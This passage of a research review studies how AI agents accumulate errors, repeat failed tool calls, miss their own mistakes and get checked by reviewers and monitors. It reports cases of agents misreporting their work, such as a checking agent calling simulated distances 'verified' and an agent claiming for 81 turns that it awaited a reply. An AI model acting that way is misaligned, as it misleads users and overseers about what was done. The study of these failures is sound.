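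Early design could still matter in ways these measures miss. For example, a search tool made of short, tidy functions that all assume the input is Python would score well on erosion but still need a rewrite when it had to support other languages. To test whether such choices cause failures, researchers could have the same agent complete the same late stage starting from two earlier versions of the program that are equally correct but designed differently.

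### Inherited code compared with clean code

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, did vary the starting code, but they changed both its correctness and its design. They divided the recent history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. In one condition, an agent worked through a project's milestones in order, building on its own code. In the other, it attempted each milestone separately, starting from the correct code the project's human developers had written up to that point.

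Leading models scored over 80% when they started from the human code. When they built on their own accumulated code, the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The difference can't come from later tasks being harder, because the milestones were the same.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the scoring. The score combines recall, which is the share of new tests the agent makes pass, with precision, which falls when existing tests break. An average milestone has 17 tests of new behaviour and more than 6,200 of existing behaviour. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 (1.6%) of the existing ones, its precision is about 15% and its score about 26%. A single error in a widely used function could break that many tests, and it can also cause failures at many later milestones. A score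 of 38% therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the software was broken.

The separate results for recall and precision show that the agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, while precision stopped improving early. Deng and colleagues also tracked individual tests after they first failed, in runs by Claude Opus 4.6. Late in a project, failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the total. The agents mostly kept their ability to write new code but did not fix their earlier faults.

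Unlike in the other two studies, the agents here also kept their context, which the harness shortened when it grew too long. This context may also have hurt performance, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the files. But it also helped in the first half of a project, where agents sometimes needed about 17% fewer turns than when they started the same milestone fresh, apparently because they already knew the code.

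The causes of errors within a single run are also hard to separate. Rahman and colleagues found that after a wrong step, the next step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Some of those later errors probably came from damaged files, some from the agent's own earlier messages, and some occurred because hard tasks produce more errors of every kind.

### Redoing the work from the original

Neither DELEGATE-52 nor SlopCodeBench tests whether an agent would do better by discarding the damaged files and redoing the work from the original. The comparison would be meaningless in DELEGATE-52 because every round trip is supposed to restore the original document, so an agent that went back to it and did nothing would get a perfect score. A useful test would need changes that are meant to last. One agent would make ten changes in sequence, and another would apply all ten to the original in a single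 pass.

SWE-Milestone does not test restarting either. Its closest comparison supplies correct code for all the earlier milestones, whereas an agent that restarts has to write that code again and may introduce new errors. The 80% score is better evidence of what an agent could do if someone first repaired everything it inherited.

DELEGATE-52 slightly favours doing everything in a single pass. Laban and colleagues labelled each task with the operations it requires, such as sorting, classifying or calculating. In single round trips on undamaged documents, GPT-5.2 averaged 94.0% on tasks with one operation and 82.6% on tasks with five. After five ordinary round trips in a row, the same model scored only 74.4%. The comparison is rough because five operations within one request are not the same as five separate requests, and few of the tasks had five operations.

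For code, the equivalent test would give an agent an empty folder and the combined specification for all the stages. The agent would then know about Go and Rust before it designed the search tool for Python. SlopCodeBench would be hard to use for this test because it excludes candidate problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt.

*When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) makes a related comparison between coding agents that receive the full specification at once and agents that receive it gradually. The second group has to make early decisions without knowing the later requirements, so any difference between the groups combines the effect of missing information with the effect of building on earlier mistakes. Restarting late in a project would remove both problems, because the agent would then have all the requirements and could begin with clean files.

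## How a failed attempt in the context affects the next one

In the document experiments, each edit began with an empty conversation, but an agent that keeps its conversation reads its earlier mistakes before every new step. Context contamination is the rise in later errors that those mistakes cause. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), a mathematical model of repeated attempts, assumes this rise occurs. It is hard to confirm from ordinary runs, because a difficult task would also produce repeated errors. Researchers therefore plant errors in a model's history and compare its next steps with those it takes after a correct history.

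### Errors planted in a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

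The researchers scored only the change from one turn to the next, so a wrong total did not automatically make the later turns wrong. If the model reported 70 when the true total was 60, and the next word was worth 5, then 75 counted as correct. Even by this measure, accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

Part of that fall could come from the growing length of the context. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an entirely correct history, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. But their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, as it did in smaller models.

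The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong sums may be another wrong sum. The same tendency lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which could explain why larger models showed the effect too.

In another test, on Gemma 3 12B only, a sliding window kept just the most recent turns in the context. The shorter the window, the longer the model stayed accurate. The method suits this task of keeping a running total because the last total, if correct, sums up everything before it. An agent converting a ledger, however, would lose the column mapping from step 2 once that step left the window.

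A window doesn't help with a wrong value that the model carries forward from its latest answer, because even the shortest window keeps that answer. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, process a long series of records and number each one. Around step 100, Serval raised the number in the model's latest answer by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When the harness stated the true count before each later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

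Giving a model a correct summary of the current state might help it more than trimming the history. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested such summaries in 100-turn dialogues about topics such as budgets and stock levels. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. Replacing the history with an exact summary kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher. But a separate program computed the summary, so the summary supplied the right values as well as removing the wrong ones. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3 70B.

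### Models that reason before answering

When Sinha and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. This considerably limits where the self-conditioning finding applies, because the leading agents now run on models that reason before they act.

The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reasoning models get extra training that rewards them for solving the task, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier totals.

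They could probably ignore those totals because the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in the context. An agent's context does not always contain the information it needs. The agent that built a website outside its Git repository had no reliable record of its location, so more reasoning about the same text might not have helped, and it needed to run a command to check.

*FoE* (2026) describes how models reuse a wrong intermediate value in later reasoning steps, and how their "corrections" often change the wording but keep the value. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra material in the context shortened models' reasoning and made them less likely to start checking their own work. Prompting them to continue with the word "wait" recovered part of the lost accuracy. Asking for checks is less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues told the Qwen3 reasoning models to recheck the whole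 sum at every turn, they barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors in the recheck.

### Wrong answers that models repeat

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of planted history. The user asks a question, the model appears to give a wrong answer, and the exchange repeats up to ten times, with nobody pointing out the mistake, before the user asks once more. Across six sets of multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of three small open models fell by 10% to 42% after one mistake and by 24% to 62% after five.

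Researchers tested seven models of 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on graduate-level science questions with four options. Most of the new wrong answers repeated the wrong answer the researchers had planted.

| Planted mistakes in the context | Share of wrong answers that repeat the planted mistake |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45% to 87% |
| 5 | 65% to 94% |
| 10 | 75% to 99% |

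A model that picked one of the three wrong options at random would match the planted one about a third of the time. The researchers chose the planted option at random, so the models were not just repeating mistakes they were already likely to make.

Mistakes in earlier turns also hurt larger models, cutting the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 36% on coding problems and 37% on geometry problems. Gemini's accuracy on the geometry problems fell even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before each answer. This is an exception to the finding that reasoning removes the effect, but the reasoning budget was small. The coding result covers only problems that each model had failed on its first try.

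Even a correct answer in the context narrows what a model tries next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 27 different programs in 50 attempts at one coding problem. When the context already showed the same working solution five times, all 50 programs it wrote were identical. Repeated attempts within one conversation may therefore add much less variety than the same number of separate attempts.

Training can reduce the problem. Nam and colleagues trained small models on histories with planted mistakes, and the models became much better at ignoring them. The models did not reliably improve at correcting their own answers over several turns, which also requires finding the right answer.

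### Why a failed call can invite a repeat

An agent usually gets more help than the models in these experiments, because a failed tool call produces an error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether that message makes the agent less likely to repeat the call. All six models in the study were small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and all became more likely to write the failed call again.

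The study measures this with a quantity called corrective gain. Let C be the context before the failed call, a the call itself, and e the error message. P(a | C) is the probability that the model writes exactly that call given C.

corrective gain = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, e)

A positive gain means that recording the failure made the call less likely, as a harness designer would want. In the main test, which used simulated office tools such as a calendar and contacts, the average gain was −17.38 in natural-log units, or about −1.03 per token. Recording the failure therefore made each token of the failed call roughly 2.8 times as likely (e^1.03) on average.

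Among a fixed set of four options (the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls), the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The correct call shares most of its text with the failed one, so it also became more likely, but by much less.

Recording a failed call adds two things to the context: the text of the call and the fact that it failed. Gumaan separated them by using a neutral message that acknowledges the call but gives no result.

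copying term = log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)

meaning term = log P(a | C, a, e) − log P(a | C, a, n)

The copying term and the meaning term add up to the corrective gain with its sign reversed. If a model learned from the error message, the meaning term would be negative. In the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the copying term was 11.67 and the meaning term was 2.24, so the gain was −13.91. The error message slightly increased the chance of a repeat, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. On average, the copying term made up 83% of the harm in the office tasks.

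In a second test, three of the models had to repair short Python programs. The interpreter's error output made them slightly less likely to produce the faulty program again, but the copying term was far larger, so the overall gain was still negative.

Rewriting the error message did little to prevent repeats, as expected if the text of the failed call causes most of the harm. Neither a hint about the correct argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably changed the probability of a repeat. An error message that quoted the call a second time made a repeat more likely. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure, such as that an argument was badly formatted, removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit came from removing the call, not from describing the failure.

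### Why deleting the failure made repetition worse

The obvious remedy is to delete the failed call and let the agent try again. Gumaan tested this and several alternatives with one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 office tasks, allowing up to six steps for each.

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
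| Keeps the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Keeps both and tells the model not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps both but blocks the exact text of the call | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Deletes the call and the message | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deleting the failed step produced by far the most repetition. The model in this test always chose the most likely next token, so the same context always gave the same output. Deletion restored exactly the context that had produced the failure, so the model made the same call again. The 80% repetition rate is close to the highest possible. An agent that fails at step 2 and repeats the call until step 6 makes five failed calls, four of them repeats.

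Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure, and that the change should be something other than the failed call itself. Following this rule for avoiding repetition did not make the agent solve more tasks. The model often wrote ordinary sentences where the harness expected a tool call, a problem that no change to the history would fix. The instruction not to repeat raised the number of solved tasks but had no clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan does not claim to know why it helped.

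Most agents can sample from a model's likely outputs, so a second attempt may differ from the first or repeat it. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B, removed the latest completed tool call and its result from each, and sampled the next action eight times. The model repeated the removed call in 48.8% of the samples, compared with 3.3% when the call and its result were left in.

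The low figure with the record present also shows that having a call in the context doesn't necessarily make the model repeat it. This doesn't contradict Gumaan's result, because these calls had run normally while his had failed, and the model was more than four times as large as any of his. *Read More, Think More* (2026) likewise found that web agents tended to repeat themselves less when they could see what they had observed in earlier steps.

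Harnesses often lose records of failed attempts when they summarise a long conversation. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B still repeated a call and got the same result in 29.0% of runs with the full history, compared with 57.3% with summaries. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of runs with such loops was 2.9 times as high when the harness had compressed the history.

Restarting with a clean context removes the failed call, but it may also remove the agent's only reason to do anything differently. Sampling can introduce some variation, and so can a short summary of the abandoned attempt, such as the one AgentRewind adds.

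### What carries over to current agents

In recent models too, the content of earlier replies can probably cause later errors. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.2 in real user conversations. Another model judged that an earlier reply had harmed 104 of 729 later ones, or about 14%, for instance because GPT-5.2 had carried over a line of code that no longer fitted. For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge no longer found the problem in any of them. Some errors would disappear in any second attempt, but hardly all 96, and the replacement text was just as long, so length alone is unlikely to have caused them. The study covered chats, though, rather than long agent runs.

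The evidence from agent runs is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning. They looked for descriptions of agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of those mistakes. But a hard task or a missing tool could lead to many of the same descriptions.

It is much less certain that a frontier agent becomes more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. In Gumaan's study, the effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. A line fitted to the six models puts the effect at zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to between 20 and 79 billion, depending on which model is left out. Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate.

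Experiments with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that these models respond to the meaning of the history as well as its wording. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after a database write and varied both the reported result and the actual one. When the write had not taken effect, the models completed 45% of tasks after a truthful failure message and 28% after a false success message. Retrying the write made sense here, whereas Gumaan's failed calls could never work. A harness that blocks all repeated calls would prevent useful retries like these.

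In a second test, an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid. The models' accuracy on the next few entries fell from 50% to 44%, although it should have risen if they mainly copied what they saw. Keeping the error in the history and adding a truthful note with the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a note without information. A note that identified the error but didn't give the correct value had no clear effect. Most of the benefit therefore came from supplying the correct value, which a real agent might not have.

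Experiments with planted histories may also overstate or understate these effects. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models when the lesson of an earlier task was out of date. The models had either done that task themselves or read a version written by the researchers. They succeeded in 46% of runs after their own experience, 58% after the written version, and 88% after a written version that included a step that checked the result. Sinha, Nam, Serval and Gumaan all planted at least some of the errors they studied, so a frontier agent's own mistakes might mislead it more than their experiments suggest.

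The direct test would be to stop a frontier agent just after a failed call, then continue the run with that call quoted, described or deleted. Pakhomov and colleagues' method could support this, since it can already restore both the history and the state of the files or database exactly. The test would need calls that can't succeed on a second try, and it would have to measure task success as well as repetition, because Gumaan's small agent repeated itself less without solving more tasks.

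## Whether agents notice their own errors

In the planning-grid experiment, the researchers knew which value was wrong and could tell the agent. An agent working alone has to notice the error itself, which takes more than the ability to recognise a wrong answer. A model that is shown the shop's ledger beside a report of $480,000 in net revenue, and asked whether the two agree, only has to compare them. An agent in the middle of the job has to think of making that comparison unprompted. If it finds the discrepancy, it still has to go back to the conversion script instead of explaining the gap away in a footnote.

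A model can be good at judging answers but poor at spotting or acting on its own mistakes, so a high score as a judge is weak evidence that an agent will catch its own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting an error, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction, while weaker models make shallow ones that are easy to fix. If so, errors could become rarer but harder to correct as models improve.

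### Checking an answer on request

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) studied noticing an error separately from fixing it. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning, then showed each model its first answers and asked whether it agreed with them.

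The models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to distinguish the two, but their accuracy barely moved. For example, a hypothetical model with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones might change 2 of the right ones (2.5%) and 5 of the wrong ones (25%) on review. If only 2 of those 5 new answers are correct, the model still has 80 right answers.

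Tao and colleagues next told the models which answers were wrong, without giving the right ones. The models fixed 17% to 41% of them. Picking at random from the three remaining options would have fixed 33%, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat that. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found a similar limit in four small open models, which solved fewer than 40% of problems even with the error's location. But outside signals of doubt steered those models away from wrong paths, and the study concludes that their main weakness was monitoring their own work as they wrote.

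The five models in the main experiment are old, but Tao and colleagues report the same lack of improvement for GPT-5.2. They argue that rereading an answer adds no information about the right one. This is too strong as a general rule, because a model can find a mistake in a long sum by adding it up again, and the human annotators in the same experiment improved from 83% to 88% without new information. But the argument fits the ledger case, where rereading the spreadsheet can't reveal the missing refunds.

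### The same error under two names

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it fails to use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. In one example, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and the model has to continue a reply that already begins "The answer is 3". The model ended the reply without correcting the error. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model corrected it.

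The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with real errors from model-written solutions. Tsui measured the difference between the two versions as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error it must correct is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average was 64.5% for the 14 open models without a reasoning mode, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

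Lack of knowledge can't explain this difference, because the same model corrected the same error in the user's message. But authorship may not fully explain it, because moving the error also changes whether the model is finishing a reply or starting a new one. Tsui points out that the design cannot separate these two effects.

Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error cut the blind spot by an average of 89.3%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with reasoning mode off rose from 4.5% to 79.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The typical example in the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined contained no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical examples in two datasets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on mathematics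 problems even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so it had probably learned a habit of rechecking.

A harness could add "Wait" after every step, but this benchmark can't measure how often that would make a model abandon a correct answer, because every item contains an error. The 64.5% also isn't the rate at which models miss their own errors in normal use. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

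### What reasoning changes

Reasoning models had small and sometimes negative blind spots in Tsui's tests. A negative blind spot means that a model corrected its own errors slightly more often than the user's. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had blind spots of −3% and −5% on the two sets of mathematics problems and 11% on the trivial questions.

Reasoning models also seem more likely to question work that looks fine. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections prompted by a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, from those that begin when the model questions a step unprompted. The reasoning models made both kinds, while the other models almost never questioned a step without a visible problem. The ledger agent's script runs without raising an error,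 so the agent would have to question its work unprompted to find the mistake.

A model can reach the right final answer without openly correcting a mistake in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted mistakes in models' reasoning on school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's R1 models reached the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the mistake remained in the reasoning, and they openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the mistake in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on a second set of problems. Silent correction does no harm when only the final answer counts, but an agent may already have written the wrong value to a file, and a correct final message wouldn't fix the file.

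The advantage of reasoning models may also be smaller outside mathematics. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight of that year's leading models to write test questions for a scientific purpose under fixed rules, then to criticise and revise them. The first attempts contained about one valid item on average, revision helped only a little, and the models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the rest. In mathematics, a model can redo a calculation and compare results, but here it had to keep checking each item against the rules.

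### Noticing mistakes during tool use

Agents make mistakes in their reasoning, and they also call the wrong tool or give a tool the wrong input. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReflecTool-Bench, which tests whether models catch such mistakes, using 968 dialogues across 10 domains and 88 tools. The dialogues include planted mistakes by both the user and the assistant. In one task, a model diagnoses the errors in someone else's dialogue. In the other, it must find and repair errors in its own earlier tool use.

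The 12 models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's, and they did much worse on their own dialogues than on others'. This agrees with Tsui's finding and extends it to tool use. Some of the difference may instead arise because users and assistants make different kinds of mistakes, and because repairing an error is harder than describing one.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) studied naturally occurring errors. Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 84% of its runs on two tool-use benchmarks, and it later recovered from only 18.7% of its wrong steps, according to the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra. On the harder benchmark, it corrected all its errors in just 3.4% of the runs that had any.

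After extra training in recovery, the same model sometimes caught errors that no tool had reported. In one run, it had to set a budget in US dollars equal to 20,000 Chinese yuan. It called the currency converter and set the budget to 20,000 in the same step. The converter returned $2,857.14, and the budget tool accepted 20,000 without an error. The agent then recognised that it had entered the amount in the wrong currency and changed it. Such cases remained rare, and the training raised the share of recovered steps by only 2.5 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning.

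Larger agents miss many of their mistakes too. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs. In 38.5% of the runs where the agent made a mistake, it never noticed the first one. When it did notice, it was usually because the environment had printed an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, the agent caught the mistake in about one run in seven. People marked the mistakes, but language models judged whether the agent had noticed, based only on what it wrote, so an agent that changed course without saying so could be counted as having missed the error.

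Agents solved fewer tasks on the benchmark where they noticed more of their errors. On SWE-bench, the agents' own reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. The agents on Terminal-Bench usually noticed but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the available feedback. In a software project, a failing test can expose an error the agent has overlooked, and a passing test can confirm the repair. An agent setting up a machine may know that something is wrong but have no way to tell whether its fix worked. The researchers call these figures directional because the samples are smaller. The two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty.

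### Evidence that agents don't use

An agent can miss an error even when evidence of it is already in its context. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to get information from a colleague, Alex Turner, through a company chat system. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two of its observations had contained evidence of the mix-up.

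To see how common this is, the researchers examined 95 other failed runs, all by systems of several agents sharing a task. Eighty-eight came from Who&When, the collection in which Zhang and colleagues labelled decisive errors. Most of the tasks were questions that require searching and calculation. A separate copy of Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, citing the step that supported each entry about timing.

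| What the annotation recorded | Failed runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 |
| An agent received this evidence but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent, tool or checker flagged something as wrong | 29 |
| A response, such as a retry or a new plan, followed | 34 |
| The response removed part of the faulty state | 4 |
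| The response removed all of it | 0 |

Evidence contradicting the error appeared in 72% of the failed runs, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one run, the checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A deviation was flagged in 31% of runs, and in another 14 runs an agent expressed uncertainty without any follow-up.

The zero in the last row partly reflects how runs and faults were selected. For each run, the form recorded the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure, so a fault that an agent had fully repaired was unlikely to qualify. Most runs in which agents fixed their errors would have succeeded and so would not be in the collection. The study therefore describes how failures unfold, but it can't show how often agents overlook evidence in general.

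Hindsight probably also raised the 72%. Claude knew that every run had failed and was told to look for contradictions, whereas a working agent sees the same observation among many others. No human has checked the records. As a partial check, Claude's starting point was within one step of the human-labelled decisive error in 59% of the Who&When runs. Both collections date from 2025, so they also cover older models.

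Some of the agents had no chance to respond. In 55% of the runs by Magentic-One, one of the two main systems, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough. Claude judged that it would in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan, a task brief or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would repeat it. The other four had damage in state that several agents shared. In some runs, a managing agent had passed its team a garbled version of the question. Returning a team member to an earlier step would leave it with the same garbled question, but starting again from the user's own wording might avoid the problem.

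These are estimates, since nobody restored the runs and tried again. The figure of 56 also depends on how closely the agent would repeat its first attempt, since a second attempt at a bad plan may turn out better.

### A new conversation as the reviewer

A model that has trouble finding errors in its own work may do better if it reviews the work without the conversation that produced it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, made up of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors ranging from runtime bugs to wrong attributions. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

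Song measured precision (the share of reported problems that were real), recall (the share of planted errors the review found) and F1, a kind of average of the two that is high only when both are high.

| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a new conversation | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The original conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
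| The finished work and the original request, in a new conversation | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The original conversation and a first review of the work | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A second review in the same conversation did not help, and a review in a new conversation was clearly better than that second review (p = 0.004), so it is better to ask for another opinion in a new conversation. But the experiment does not establish that a review in a new conversation beats a single review in the original one. In that comparison, which is the fairest test of whether separation itself helps, the difference was only 1.5 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

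The paper's first version reported that the new conversation had a clear advantage over self-review too, based on the first of three rounds, in which it scored 37.2% and self-review 25.7%. In the second round, self-review scored higher. Song later excluded the third round of self-reviews because there was no way to confirm that its records were unedited model output. Including it would have made the new conversation's advantage statistically significant, so the conclusion depends heavily on that decision.

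The reviewers' different languages also complicate the results. The work was in Korean, and reviewers in the original conversation wrote in Korean, while those in new conversations wrote in English. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have lowered the English reviews' scores.

In all four conditions, fewer than a third of the errors were caught. The reviewer that saw only the finished work found 48% of the factual errors but 19% of the important omissions, the kind of error in the shop's ledger. Omissions are understandably harder to find, since a reader can check a stated fact against general knowledge, but an omission may leave nothing to check.

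In an informal example from Song's own paper, a reviewer in a fresh conversation found 15 errors in the draft, including numbers in the abstract that did not match the tables. It missed wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 references. A second reviewer, in another conversation, concentrated on the references and found those errors. The two reviewers were equally independent of the author's conversation, but they looked for different things.

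### Which signals would catch the missing refunds

An agent can learn of an error from tool messages, tests, a second look at the source, or an independent reviewer. In the ledger case, how useful each one is depends mainly on whether it uses the original 1,200 rows.

| Signal | Would it catch the missing refunds? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The conversion script's message | Not by itself | The script finishes normally and prints 1,160 rows |
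| A test that every amount is a positive number | No | It repeats the mistake in the script |
| A test that the spreadsheet and the ledger have the same number of rows | Yes | 1,160 does not equal 1,200 |
| Rereading the spreadsheet and summary | No | Both give $480,000 |
| Recounting and adding up the original ledger | Yes | It has 1,200 rows and a net total of $450,000 |
| A reviewer with only the finished report | Unlikely | The reviewer could only ask why there are no refunds |
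| A reviewer with the report and the ledger | Yes, if it compares them | The source contradicts the report |

When agents noticed their own errors in Rahman and colleagues' study, it was usually because of a tool message. Agents get these messages without any extra work, but the messages show only whether a command ran, not whether it did what the user wanted.

Tests can be more specific, and they can reveal errors the agent doesn't suspect. But an agent that writes its own tests may repeat its misunderstanding in them. Even tests written by someone else can miss the relevant case, as when the public tests for the web-page program barely covered floating elements.

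Going back to the ledger is the most reliable option here because the script did not alter it. This also tests the agent's belief directly, whereas rechecking the charts would show only whether they match the spreadsheet.

An independent reviewer can check for problems the agent did not check for itself, but it may also raise many false alarms. When Rahman and colleagues gave models complete SWE-bench runs and asked whether anything had gone wrong, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs but also, by the study's figures, about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the failed runs and about 17% of the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues tested a monitor on unfinished coding runs. Like Opus, it flagged runs sparingly, and it missed most of the lost ones.

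In the study by Wang and colleagues, Claude also estimated which safeguards could have caught each fault. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of the failed runs, requirements written down at the start in 67%, rechecking beliefs against the environment in 43%, and tests in 21%. Most of these runs involved answering questions and had few tests to run, so the 21% probably understates the value of tests in coding. The 74% assumes that the judge would recognise the evidence, which is doubtful because real reviewers raise false alarms and miss failures.

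For the shop, the easiest protection is a short command, run right after step 3, that counts the rows and totals the amounts in both files. At that point nothing else depends on the spreadsheet, and the repair would mean changing one line of the script and rerunning it. The check would also detect a $300 refund that had become $800, because the totals would differ. It would miss a refund entered under the wrong month, which leaves both the count and the total unchanged. To detect that, the agent would have to compare the monthly totals or the individual rows.

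## Finding the step that caused the fault

An agent that compares its total with the bank statement at step 10 can see that $30,000 is unaccounted for, but the comparison doesn't show that the script it ran at step 3 caused the discrepancy. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, while an agent can fail silently and show the consequences many steps later. In the Who&When runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a median of 67% of the run lay between the fault and the wrong answer or the end of the run. An agent that notices the symptom but misjudges the cause may spend its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem.

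### Two definitions of the cause

Some researchers look for the earliest faulty step. Rahman and colleagues, for example, asked annotators to mark the first decision that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. Others look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The earliest faulty step and the decisive error can be different steps. Suppose that at step 1 the agent looks only at the top of the shop's ledger and notes in its plan that every row is a sale. At step 3 it writes a script that keeps only positive amounts, dropping the refunds. Step 1 is the earliest faulty step. It is also the decisive error if the agent would have kept the refunds after writing a correct note. If the agent would have written the same filter anyway, the decisive error is step 3.

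The difference matters for a rewind, because returning to the moment before step 3 would also bring back the false note.

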